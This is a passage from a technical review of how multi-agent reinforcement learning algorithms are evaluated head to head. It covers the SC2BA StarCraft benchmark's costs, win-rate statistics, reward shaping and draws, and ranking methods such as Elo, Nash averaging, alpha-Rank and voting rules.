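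Hawili and colleagues' tournament allows at most 255 million game steps and eight hours on one graphics card. For about the same number of steps, the methods based on PPO needed 3.6 to 4.3 hours, QMIX needed 5.5 hours and a newer relative of VDN needed 6.9 hours.

A good learning algorithm with bad settings, such as the wrong size for each update, can lose to a worse one. Before their tournament, Hawili and colleagues ran two studies, with 84 training runs in total, to find suitable settings for every method. Li and colleagues list parameter settings among the things that can distort a contest, but they describe no comparable search in their protocol. Some of their algorithms may therefore have used settings that suit a scripted enemy better than a learning one.

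The starting networks are another source of unfairness. Li and colleagues used two kinds, random ones and ones already trained against the built-in bot. From a random start, the team that first learns to attack effectively wins nearly every game for a while, and the other has few successes to learn from. Pre-trained networks avoid this stage, but an algorithm that learns well against the bot starts with a better team, so its advantage in the scripted test carries over into the contest. The overall curves do not separate the two kinds of start, so they cannot show whether DOP's lead depends on either.

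The most obvious omission is MAPPO, which was already a standard method in 2025 and which Li and colleagues cite. Later StarCraft results suggest that it would have been a serious competitor. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026), MAPPO was far ahead of all the other standard methods in every scenario but one, which was won by COMA, the weakest algorithm in SC2BA. Without MAPPO, the contest can't show whether DOP is the best policy-based method or only the best of the three that took part.

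### What it costs to play every pair

Eight algorithms form 36 pairings, 28 between different algorithms and eight of an algorithm with itself. The figures below are calculated from the stated protocol, and Li and colleagues do not report them. The figures exclude the training of the frozen opponents and of any pre-trained starting networks.

| Test | Calculation | Training runs | Game steps |
|---|---|---|---|
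| Scripted enemy, 2 million steps | 8 algorithms × 7 scenarios × 5 runs | 280 | 0.56 billion |
| Mixed mode, 2 million steps | 8 algorithms × 10 scenarios × 5 runs | 400 | 0.8 billion |
| Paired mode, 10 million steps | 36 pairings × 7 scenarios × 5 runs | 1,260 | 12.6 billion |

Paired mode needs 22.5 times as many steps as the scripted test. The number of pairings accounts for a factor of 4.5, and the longer training accounts for a factor of five. Each step also takes more computation because two teams are learning from it.

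Samvelyan and colleagues reported that one SMAC run took 8 to 16 hours on a graphics card of the time. If two million steps still took that long, the scripted test would need 2,240 to 4,480 hours on one card, and paired mode 50,400 to 100,800 hours, or roughly 6 to 12 years. Newer hardware and parallel runs shorten these times, but the ratio between the tests stays about the same.

The gap between paired mode and the other two tests widens with every new algorithm. Testing MAPPO against the script in seven scenarios would take 35 runs and 70 million steps. Adding it to the mixed contest would take 50 runs and 100 million steps, as long as the pool stayed the same. Paired mode would take 315 runs and 3.15 billion steps, because MAPPO would have to train against the eight existing algorithms and itself. The tenth algorithm would need 350 runs in paired mode.

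Contests between frozen policies avoid most of this computation because each team trains only once. The nine entrants in Hawili and colleagues' tournament also formed 36 pairings, and all 7,200 games took 8.2 minutes on one graphics card. Their game runs much faster than StarCraft II, but the main saving comes from not training a new team for each pairing. Each later entrant will play only the nine strongest teams so far, so the computation needed to add one won't grow. However, such a tournament can't replace paired mode as a test of adaptation.

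By December 2026, no other group appeared to have published results from SC2BA, and the paper by Li and colleagues still had only one version. Hawili and colleagues compared their game with sixteen other benchmarks in October 2026 but did not include SC2BA. *SLICR*, which appeared a month later, needed frozen learned opponents for StarCraft battles. SC2BA's mixed mode provides opponents of this kind, but *SLICR* connected SMAC-HARD to PyMARL and trained its own.

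## What can a win rate or a return show?

Most head-to-head contests produce a win rate, the share of games that an algorithm won against some set of opponents. The win rate depends on the opponents as much as on the algorithm. It also depends on luck in the test games and in training, and luck in training takes much more compute to average out.

### The average of a closed pool

In a closed pool, every opponent is also a competitor, as in SC2BA's paired mode. Let w(A, B) be the share of games that A wins against B, and d(A, B) the share that end in a draw. Every game has one of three results, so

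w(A, B) + w(B, A) + d(A, B) = 1

When an algorithm plays itself, its win rate is the average for the two copies, and the same equation holds. Adding up the equations for all pairs counts every win rate twice and every draw rate once. Averaged over all members of the pool,

mean win rate = (1 − mean draw rate) / 2

If 10% of games in a pool of eight teams end in draws, the average win rate is 45%, however good the teams are. All eight win rates can rise together only if draws become rarer. For example, the average rises from 40% to 45% if draws fall from 20% to 10%, which could happen just because the teams attack sooner. A rising win rate in a closed pool is therefore not evidence of absolute skill.

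Li and colleagues report medians of five training runs, so the two win rates and the share of draws need not add up to exactly 100%. Suppose A wins 60%, 60%, 30%, 30% and 30% of its games against B in the five runs, while B wins 40%, 40%, 30%, 70% and 70%. The average win rates are 42% and 50%, and the remaining 8% of games are draws. But the medians are 30% and 40%, and subtracting them from 100% leaves 30%, far more than the actual share of draws. If there were no draws, the two medians would add up to exactly 100%.

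The average has no such limit when the opponents are not also competitors, as in mixed mode. But one weak opponent can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example.

| Opponent | Algorithm A wins | Algorithm B wins |
|---|---|---|
| First strong opponent | 55% | 60% |
| Second strong opponent | 55% | 60% |
| Average over these two | 55% | 60% |
| Weak opponent | 100% | 70% |
| Average over all three | 70% | 63% |

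Neither algorithm has changed, and both averages are correct. B is the better choice against strong opponents, and A is better if weak ones are common.

Li and Wellman found something similar when they compared 17 methods in a negotiation game. Their pool included a player that chose at random, one that never agreed to an offer and one that always did. One method, G-Search-IDPPO, earned a higher average payoff against the pool than another, R-NaD (6.09 to 5.98). But against a mixture of the strongest methods, G-Search-IDPPO earned 0.48 less than the best available reply, while R-NaD earned 0.05 less. Li and Wellman warn that success against weak strategies can distort such averages.

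### How many games does it take?

Even against a fixed opponent, a team's score varies from test to test. If its true win rate is p and it plays n independent games, about 95% of such tests give a result within

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

of the true rate. For 32 games and a true rate of 50%, this is 0.17, or 17 percentage points. A team with an even chance in every game will therefore often win 40% or 60% of a test.

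SC2BA's threshold for a lead is much smaller, at 1/32 or about three points, although medians of five runs vary less than single tests. If all the teams in paired mode were equally strong, luck in the test games would still make each median vary by about nine points either way. An algorithm's score in a scenario averages eight medians, and the gap between two such scores would vary by about five points. Li and colleagues also smooth the results, which reduces the noise further but mixes different stages of training.

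A three-point lead at one moment in training is therefore weak evidence. DOP's lead for most of training in four scenarios is better evidence, though the points along a curve are not independent because they come from the same few training runs.

The next table shows how many games a direct match needs to distinguish a better team from an equal one. It assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning the test would detect the difference in four out of five attempts.

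| True win rate of the better team | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 29 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

Comparing two teams through a common opponent takes more games than playing them against each other. If one team wins 50% of its games against a script and the other wins 55%, detecting the difference takes about 1,565 games per team, or four times as many in total as a direct match. This advantage of head-to-head evaluation does not depend on the quality of the opponents.

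Chance can enter through the game itself or through the players' random choices. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, prove that the formula still holds for wins and losses, because each game is still a single draw with an overall probability p. But the games have to be independent. If neither the game nor the players use fresh random numbers, every repetition gives the same result.

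Playing each game twice, with the same random seed and the sides swapped, as Hawili and colleagues do, can also make the estimate more precise. Goodman and colleagues calculated the gain for 11 board and card games and found that it was small in most of them. Over 1,000 games of Hearts, the total width of the 95% interval shrank from 5.8 to 5.4 points. Poker was the exception, where the width fell from 6.2 to 3.5 because the cards decide so many hands.

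### More games or more training runs?

More test games can't show how strong the algorithm's next team would be. Suppose that an algorithm produces R teams, each of which plays E games, and that the teams' true win rates have a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the average score is then approximately

σ² / R + p(1 − p) / (R × E)

Playing more games shrinks only the second term. However large E becomes, the first term stays the same.

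The first term is often the larger one. *Territory Paint Wars* reports ten training runs of one algorithm, differing only in their seeds. The trained policies won between 55.7% and 93.9% of their games against a player that moved at random, with an average of 77.1% and a standard deviation of 12.6 points. Most policies played only 100 test games, but luck in those games explains little of the spread. Without that luck, the standard deviation would be about 12 points, which gives the following intervals.

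| Training runs | Games per run | Games in total | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 160 | about 18 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15 points |
| 10 | 32 | 320 | 10 points |
| 20 | 32 | 640 | 7 points |

Ten runs totaling 320 games give a better estimate than five runs totaling 5,000. The table uses Student's t distribution, which widens the interval because the spread is hard to estimate from a few runs.

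*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many runs are needed to establish a claimed improvement. With a standard deviation of five points between runs, each method needs 16 runs to establish a five-point gain, 44 for a three-point gain and about 99 for a two-point gain. With the 12-point spread, a five-point gain requires about 90 runs per method. The guide warns against using the variation between test episodes in this calculation, because it doesn't measure how much results differ between runs.

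Few researchers can do so many runs, but going from two or three to five or ten makes a large difference. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every method 20 times on eight tasks. The 95% interval was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores. A narrow interval from three runs may therefore be a coincidence.

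Researchers still often evaluate algorithms using many more games than training runs. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) tests its main agents on 2,000 games each but trains each algorithm with only two seeds. *TANDEM* (2026) compares one trained policy per method over 100 episodes and states that the comparison applies only to those policies.

Ten frozen QMIX teams and ten frozen DOP teams form 100 pairings, but the results are not independent, because one unusually bad QMIX team affects ten of them. Treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* avoids this by using each team in only one pairing when it calculates intervals.

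Li and Wellman keep all the pairings and resample the training runs instead. They trained each learning method with ten seeds and simulated 20,000 games for every pair of policies. They repeatedly drew ten seeds per method at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results. If a weak policy appears twice in a draw, all its games count twice, so the interval reflects how much one policy can affect the results. This uses the data better than discarding most of the pairings.

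SC2BA's paired mode doesn't have this problem, because the two teams in each run train together and don't play teams from other runs. Each pairing therefore gives only five independent results.

### Intervals and averages

The standard advice on small numbers of runs comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then sampled smaller sets of runs to see how much published scores could vary. The published medians, which came from 5 to 20 runs, were often well above or below what such experiments give on average. The published ranking of one pair of algorithms was probably reversed. Reliable medians would have needed 50 to 100 runs.

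Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval calculated by stratified bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as the experiment had, at random and with replacement. Some runs then appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the overall score from the runs drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

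The method worked well with ten runs per task, but its intervals were too narrow with three. Fixing the random seeds doesn't solve this, because it doesn't show how the algorithm would perform with other seeds and may favour some algorithms.

For the overall score, they prefer the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. One unusual run has little influence on this score, and it varies less than a median. In a head-to-head contest, though, the discarded results may be the important ones. With eight opponents and five runs against each, an algorithm has 40 results, and the interquartile mean drops the lowest ten. If the algorithm loses every game to two of the opponents, those losses don't lower its score. It would be better to average over the runs against each opponent separately and publish the whole table.

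Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one algorithm scores higher than a run of another on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, this probability was only 50–70% for several published improvements.

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* adapts this advice to teams. A third of the 75 papers it reviewed gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Its protocol requires ten training runs, with 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps. The best policy from each run then plays 320 more episodes, and researchers report returns and win rates with bootstrap intervals. The separate final test matters because a policy chosen for its high score in 32 episodes was probably also lucky in them. In paired mode, however, choosing the best policy this way makes little sense, because a high win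 rate may only mean that the opponent was weak at that point in training.

The choice of maps can also affect whether one algorithm appears better than another. In Samvelyan and colleagues' original results, QMIX was better than VDN across 14 StarCraft maps. When the protocol's designers reanalysed those results on six of the maps, two from each level of difficulty, the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster. Under the protocol, benchmark designers should therefore fix the set of maps in advance.

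The protocol rescales returns so that the worst algorithm on a task gets 0 and the best gets 1, which makes scores depend again on which algorithms are in the pool. Algorithms with returns of 10, 15 and 20 score 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a fourth algorithm with a return of 0 changes their scores to 0.5, 0.75 and 1, even though their returns are the same. Rescaling by fixed limits, such as the lowest and highest possible returns, would avoid this.

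The same tools were still standard in 2026. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends bootstrap intervals and warns about making many comparisons at once. SC2BA has 28 pairings of different algorithms, which make 196 comparisons over seven scenarios. If all the algorithms were equally good, about ten comparisons would still appear significant at the 5% level. The textbook's remedies include the Bonferroni correction, which here would divide the 5% threshold by 196.

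Repeating training and reporting how much results vary between runs is good practice, and it is feasible when training takes little enough compute. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) used 20 training runs of its method on two small board games and five on two larger ones, and reported intervals across runs. However, its direct matches against AlphaZero used only five pairs of policies.

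### Good returns without winning

SMAC's default reward gives points for damage and kills as well as for winning, a practice called reward shaping. Researchers can switch to a sparse version that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but an untrained team may then lose thousands of battles, with nothing to learn from, before its first win.

A team with a win rate of zero can still earn more than half of the maximum shaped return, for example when five marines fight six. Under the default reward, before rescaling, the five can earn at most 530 points: 270 for damage, 60 for kills and 200 for winning. If both sides shoot equally well and concentrate their fire, the five lose but collect 177 points, a third of the maximum. If they lose after killing five enemies and leaving the sixth one hit from death, they collect 317 points, or 60%.

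Similarly, in SC2BA's test against COMA, some returns approached 0.6 even though the teams won almost no battles. The match with the 60% limit may be a coincidence, because SC2BA also subtracts points for a team's own losses.

Shaped rewards can also rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose two policies play 3m against the same opponent. When policy A loses, it has landed seven hits without a kill. When policy B loses, it has killed two marines and left the third a single hit from death.

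| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Battles won | 50% | 40% |
| Average return, shaped reward (maximum 20) | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Average return, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss | 0 | −0.2 |

B has the higher shaped return, but A wins more often. Returns from papers with different reward rules are therefore not comparable, even if the papers use the same map and opponent. Rescaling the returns to between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the rules still weight a kill, an injury and a win differently.

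The rule for closed pools doesn't apply to shaped returns either. With the +1 and −1 reward, one team's gain is the other's loss, so the average return is always zero. If both teams are rewarded for damage, both returns can rise together just because the teams deal more of it.

A badly scaled reward can make the return almost meaningless. In an early version of *Territory Paint Wars*, players could lock squares on a board, and a programming error rewarded them for every locked square again at each step. Returns ranged from −10,000 to +10,000, and the trained policy won only 26.8% of its games against random moves. The program also decided the winner by comparing total rewards, so even the recorded wins were unreliable. The corrected version instead counts the squares each player holds.

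Shaping may still work for training, though. In the corrected game, a policy trained without any reward for winning won 87.1% of its games against random moves, compared with 93.9% for the full method with the same seed. Each figure comes from only one run, but the results suggest that rewards for gaining and locking squares were enough for the policy to learn to win.

Returns are most useful when the win rate is stuck at 0% or 100%. In the test against COMA, QMIX's slight progress near the end would be hard to see from wins alone. A team that loses narrowly has learned more than one that loses without hitting anything, and only the return distinguishes them. If two teams always win, a reward that subtracts points for a team's own losses can distinguish them. SMAC's default reward can't, because a team earns about the same 20 points whether one of its marines survives or all of them do.

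Simple measures, such as the number of surviving units, may be easier to interpret than a return. Hong and colleagues tested how closely several such measures followed the win rate on their StarCraft maps. Damage to critical targets followed it most closely, ahead of unit survival, while how often units used their special abilities followed it less closely. However, they left out every case with a win rate of zero, where researchers most need another measure.

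### Draws and time limits

The rule for scoring a battle that runs out of time can change a ranking. In SMAC, such a battle counts as a defeat for the learned team, which is reasonable when the opponent is a script and the task is to destroy it. With two learned teams, the rule would have to favour one side or count the battle as a defeat for both.

Suppose policy C wins 40% of its games, draws 40% and loses 20%, while policy D wins 45% and loses 55%. If a draw counts as half a win, C scores 60% and D 45%. Excluding draws, C wins 67% of its games and D still wins 45%. A paper that reports only win rates would make D look better, although D loses more often than it wins.

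If a draw counts as half a win, the average score in a closed pool is always 50%, so one algorithm's score can rise only if others fall. But the usual formula for sampling error then overstates the error, because half points vary less than wins and losses. For policy C's 32 games, the formula gives an interval of plus or minus 17 percentage points, when the correct figure is about 13.

The rule also affects how the teams play if it is part of the reward. Under Leroy and colleagues' rule, which favours the team with more hit points left, a team that is slightly ahead has a reason to run away until time is up. SC2BA's penalty for draws discourages this. A longer time limit also gives cautious teams more time to turn draws into wins. It is safest to publish wins, draws and losses separately, along with the time limit, so that readers can apply whichever scoring rule they prefer.

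## How can a table of results be turned into a ranking?

When every team has played every other, the win rates form a table with one row per team. The simplest method ranks teams by their average win rate, but including a single weak opponent can change the ranking. Researchers have therefore borrowed other methods from chess, game theory, evolutionary biology and elections. Each produces a ranking from almost any table, even one where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

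### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player i a rating rᵢ. The predicted result of a match depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ) / 400))

A team rated 1600 should beat a team rated 1400 in 76% of games. After each game, the rating changes to

new rᵢ = rᵢ + K × (S − P)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If K is 32, the favourite in this example gains 8 points by winning and loses 24 by losing.

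Researchers who already have the whole table can fit Elo ratings to it directly. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) showed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that the fitted ratings make each player's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. Very different tables can have the same totals, and therefore the same ratings. Eight teams have 28 pairwise win rates, but their Elo ratings contain only seven independent differences, so the ratings lose some of the information in the table.

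Nothing is lost if the odds multiply. Suppose A beats B in 60% of games, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C equally often. Elo then requires A to beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. In general, Balduzzi and colleagues proved that Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly if and only if, for every three players,

log(p_AB / p_BA) + log(p_BC / p_CB) + log(p_CA / p_AC) = 0

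where p_AB is the probability that A beats B. In other words, the log-odds around any triangle must cancel out.

Elo can fit a table of results exactly only if A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C, for every three agents. A table can fail this condition even if it contains no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is clearly A, B, C, but A's odds of beating C are much higher than the product of the other two odds. If the pool contains ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C in only 63% of games.

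### Three Go programs in a circle

Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to published results for eight Go programs, seven of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Three of the eight formed a cycle: an AlphaGo version that used a value network (which estimates who is winning), one that used a policy network (which suggests moves), and an older program called Zen.

| Match | Observed | Elo's prediction |
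|---|---|---|
| Value-network version beats policy-network version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy-network version beats Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen beats value-network version | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three matches. No set of ratings could predict all three correctly, because each program would need a higher rating than the one it beats, and the wins form a cycle.

Balduzzi and colleagues also tested an extension called multidimensional Elo, which gives each player extra numbers to describe cyclic strengths. With two extra numbers per program, it predicted all three winners, giving them win probabilities of 72%, 98% and 55%. The extra numbers improve the predictions, but only the ordinary rating can be used to rank the programs.

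Cycles also make Elo ratings depend on the schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that if the log-odds of winning don't sum to zero around a cycle, there are always two schedules that give different final ratings, however many games the players play. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, the three ratings are equal. If A and C never meet, A ends up 147 points above B and 294 above C. If A and B never meet, B comes first and A last.

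Hamilton and colleagues also proved that the final ratings are unique for any fixed schedule that connects all the players. A complete round robin, such as the one Leroy and colleagues used for their StarCraft teams, at least prevents the schedule from favouring anyone. Online game platforms often match players with similar ratings, so the schedule depends on the ratings.

### Real cycles and lucky ones

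A cycle in a table of results may be due to chance. If three teams are equally strong, each match is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes of their three matches are cycles. Eight equal teams contain 56 groups of three, so chance would produce 14 cycles on average, ignoring ties. If the teams are exactly equal, playing more games doesn't reduce this number, but it makes the winning margins tiny.

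When the teams do differ, false cycles disappear as the number of games grows. *Game Arena* (2026) compares eight language models at Werewolf, a party game about finding the players with secret roles. Small samples of the games contained cycles, but the full set of 31,472 had none.

*VGC-Bench* (2025) reports a more convincing cycle among learned agents in competitive Pokémon, with 100 games per match. An agent trained by fictitious play beat one that had first learned to imitate human games by 83 to 17. The second agent beat a third, trained by a method called double oracle, also by 83 to 17. The third agent beat the first by 62 to 38. Elo ratings fitted to these three results alone predict that the first agent beats the third in 64% of games, but it won only 38%.

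The last match is the weakest part of the evidence for a cycle. Two equal agents would produce a result at least that lopsided about 2% of the time, and the full comparison had 55 pairings among 11 agents in which such a result could appear by chance. A few hundred more games between those two agents would remove most of the doubt. Showing that the three training methods form a cycle, rather than just these three agents, would also take new training runs.

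### Nash averaging and the problem of copies

In the earlier cycle with 70% win rates, each of the three teams has an average win rate of 50%, which seems fair. If someone enters an exact copy of B, A beats both copies, so its average rises to (70 + 70 + 30) / 3 = 57%. C loses to both and falls to 43%, even though neither A nor C has changed and C still beats A.

This can easily happen by accident, because researchers often enter several versions of their own method, and the versions may play almost identically. An opponent that does well against them then gains from each extra version.

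Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, removes this effect by weighting the opponents. If two managers each secretly choose a team to send into a match, a manager who always sends A will lose to one who sends C, so both have to vary their choices. With three teams, the only safe plan is to send each a third of the time. This plan is the Nash equilibrium of the managers' game, and each team's score is its average result against that mix of teams.

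When there are two copies of B, the managers still send A and C a third of the time each, and the copies share the remaining third. Any split between the copies is an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the most even one, technically the equilibrium with maximum entropy, so each copy gets one sixth. The scores are then

- A: ⅓ × 50% + ⅓ × 70% + ⅓ × 30% = 50%
- each copy of B: ⅓ × 30% + ⅓ × 50% + ⅓ × 70% = 50%
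- C: ⅓ × 70% + ⅓ × 30% + ⅓ × 50% = 50%

In each line, the three terms are the results against A, against the two copies of B, and against C. The original method averages log-odds instead of percentages, which makes no difference in this symmetrical case.

If one team beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other team's score is its result against the winner. Weak opponents then have no influence on the scores, which may not suit someone who expects to meet them. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't let users choose the weights.

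A more serious problem is that a tiny change in win rates can change the scores a lot. Suppose A beats B in 82% of games, B beats C in 82%, and C beats A in 50.5%. These results barely form a cycle, but Nash averaging ties all three. If A instead beats C in 50.5% of games, A gets all the weight and B's score drops from 50% to 18%. A change of one percentage point in a match that doesn't involve B moves B from joint first to a distant last. Distinguishing even a 51% win rate from 50% takes nearly 20,000 games, so in practice the ranking would depend on luck.

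The equilibrium can also depend heavily on who takes part. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight programs playing 54 Atari games, with the second manager choosing the game instead of an opponent. Only four games received any weight. After they added a human and a player that moved at random, four games again received weight, but only one of them had received weight before. One of the four programs that had tied for first was no longer among the leaders.

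### α-Rank

In games that aren't contests between two opposed sides, equilibria can be hard to find, and there may be several that aren't equally good. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes a ranking that doesn't require finding an equilibrium.

In the version for two-player games with equal sides, α-Rank imagines a population of m individuals that all use the same policy. Occasionally, one individual switches to another policy at random. The newcomer's policy then either spreads to everyone or dies out. Let d be the newcomer's payoff against the old policy minus the old policy's payoff against the newcomer. The probability that the newcomer takes over is

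(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

or 1/m if d is zero. The population moves from policy to policy in this way for ever, and a policy's score is the share of time that the population spends using it.

The number α controls how strongly selection favours the better policy. In a population of 50, a new policy that wins 70% of its games against the old one takes over in 4.5% of cases if α is 0.1, and in 98% if α is 10. If α is 1,000, even a new policy that wins 51% takes over almost every time. When α is high, the ranking therefore depends on which policy wins more often in each pairing and hardly at all on the margin.

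Close matches therefore require many games. In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) found that reasonably accurate scores took about 1,000 games per pairing in a contest between ten simulated football agents, and more as α increased. If α is infinite, the number of games needed to get every comparison right grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap, so halving that gap quadruples the number of games.

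α-Rank remains in use, though. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare 16 algorithms within each game, then combines the games with a voting method.

### Elections between algorithms

Voting methods treat each game as a ballot, so A beating B counts as a vote for A over B. Lanctot and colleagues argue that evaluators can then choose a voting rule by its known properties, which economists and mathematicians have studied for centuries.

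A ranking should put a team first if it beats each of the others head to head. Elo and average win rates don't guarantee this. If C wins 60% of its games against A and 60% against B, and A wins 80% against B, then A and C both average 60% and get the same Elo rating. Copeland's method, which counts the pairings that each team wins and loses, puts C first.

Maximal lotteries, the rule that Lanctot and colleagues prefer, works much like Nash averaging but uses votes for minus votes against. To get a full ranking, they remove the winner or winners and repeat the calculation with the remaining teams. Teams that share a place may be part of a cycle. If every game is a vote, however, pairs that play more games have more influence. A 55–45 split over 1,000 games gives a margin of 100 votes, while a 90–10 split over 100 games gives only 80.

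No rule has every desirable property. For example, a team that wins each of two separate sets of games should also win when the sets are combined, and a team that beats all the others should come first. No rule that always gives a definite result can guarantee both. Maximal lotteries satisfies both only because its result can be a set of probabilities.

The other methods all produce a three-way tie for the original cycle, but their results differ once an extra copy of B is added.

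| Method | A | Each copy of B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Elo, relative to B | +35 | 0 | −35 |
| α-Rank with very large α, share of time | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Copeland, pairings won minus pairings lost | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Nash averaging | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Maximal lotteries | tied | tied | tied |

α-Rank favours A because a population that uses C can now lose to either copy of B, so it stays with C for only half as long as before. Ranked pairs and Schulze, two other voting rules, are also protected against copies. But this protection has limits in practice. Two networks trained by QMIX with different seeds are rarely exact copies, and an equilibrium may give all the weight to whichever is slightly better.

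Some evidence suggests that voting methods can predict results better than Elo. Lanctot and colleagues used 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. They ranked the players from most of the games, using Elo and several voting methods, and tested how well each ranking predicted the finishing order in the other 3,000. Copeland's method made significantly fewer errors than Elo, but Borda, another well-known voting method, made more than Elo. It's unclear how far this applies to two-team battles, because Elo was designed for two players and had to treat each Diplomacy game as 21 separate matches.

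### Ranking algorithms instead of networks

All these methods rank the entries in the table, which are usually one trained network per algorithm. Li and Wellman's framework ranks the algorithms themselves. In it, choosing an algorithm is a move in a larger game, called the meta-game. A player who chooses MAPPO gets a MAPPO policy from a random training run, and the payoff is the average over training runs.

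They tested 17 methods, 14 of which learn, on a negotiation game in which two players divide a set of items. Each player values the whole set at 10 points, but they value the individual items differently, and both get nothing without a deal. With ten seeds per method, Li and Wellman drew a million resampled tables, each with 17 rows and 17 columns. For each table they did the following:

1. They found an equilibrium, a mixture of methods against which no method in the table does better than those in the mixture. If there were several, they looked for the one with the highest entropy.
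2. They calculated each method's regret, which is the best payoff that any of the 17 methods gets against the mixture minus the payoff of the method in question.

Among the 17 methods, any with zero regret is a best choice against strong opponents. The 95% intervals below are based on how much the results vary across the resampled tables.

Li and Wellman used two versions of the game. In the first, players have up to ten rounds to agree, and there is no penalty for waiting. The second allows up to 30 rounds, but each round has a 12.5% chance of ending the game without a deal, and a deal loses 6.5% of its value with each round. The table shows five of the methods.

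| Method | First game: average payoff | First game: regret | Second game: average payoff | Second game: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Search-R-NaD | 6.16 | 0.00 | 6.15 | 0.00 |
| R-NaD | 5.98 | 0.05 | 6.12 | 0.05 |
| FCP | 5.80 | 1.12 | 5.86 | 0.36 |
| MAPPO | 5.60 | 0.72 | 5.31 | 1.14 |
| Random offers | 2.39 | 4.27 | 2.37 | 4.16 |

R-NaD is a self-play method, and G-Search-R-NaD adds a search through possible continuations before each move. FCP trains a policy against partners of different skill levels.

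In the first game, FCP has a higher average payoff than MAPPO but also a higher regret. The 95% intervals for the two methods don't overlap on either measure, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. FCP tends to produce cooperative policies that readily agree to a deal. This probably works well against weaker opponents, while the strongest ones can hold out for more. In the second game, where delay reduces payoffs, FCP does better than MAPPO on both measures.

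The top of the ranking is more stable. The same four methods, three of which search before moving, have the lowest regret in both games, in the same order. But the gap between first and second place is far smaller than the uncertainty. Lower in the first game's ranking, MAPPO's interval overlaps with those of the next three methods, so the order of places ten to thirteen means little.

Regret depends on which equilibrium is used, and a negotiation can have several. The highest-entropy rule narrows the choice but can still leave more than one. Li and Wellman also accept that if there is good reason to expect opponents with particular flaws, measuring regret against those opponents makes more sense.

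The same approach would also work for StarCraft. Training each of SC2BA's eight algorithms with ten seeds would take 80 runs per scenario, compared with 180 in paired mode. The 2,800 pairings between teams from different algorithms would then need only test games, although these games couldn't measure adaptation.

### Which matches are worth playing?

A round robin includes as many games between badly mismatched algorithms as between evenly matched ones. Rowland and colleagues designed a procedure that instead keeps a list of undecided comparisons, plays more games for those, and removes a comparison once the confidence intervals of its two payoffs no longer overlap. Using somewhat looser intervals cut the number of games played to about a tenth in simple test games, with few extra errors.

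Close matches can still use up all the games allowed. In the contest between ten football agents, the stricter versions of the procedure used all 100,000. Some versions that required very high confidence used most of those games on a few pairings and got many of the others wrong. Rowland and colleagues found that accepting a higher risk of error in each comparison reduced the total number of errors, because it spread the games more widely across the pairings.

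In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more generally. At each step, a method chooses a task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. The researchers then count the pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order. The table shows the average share of wrongly ordered pairs over 10,000 steps, for eight agents on 50 artificial tasks and for eight agents on 57 Atari games.

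| Method | Artificial tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Copeland | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 10.6% |

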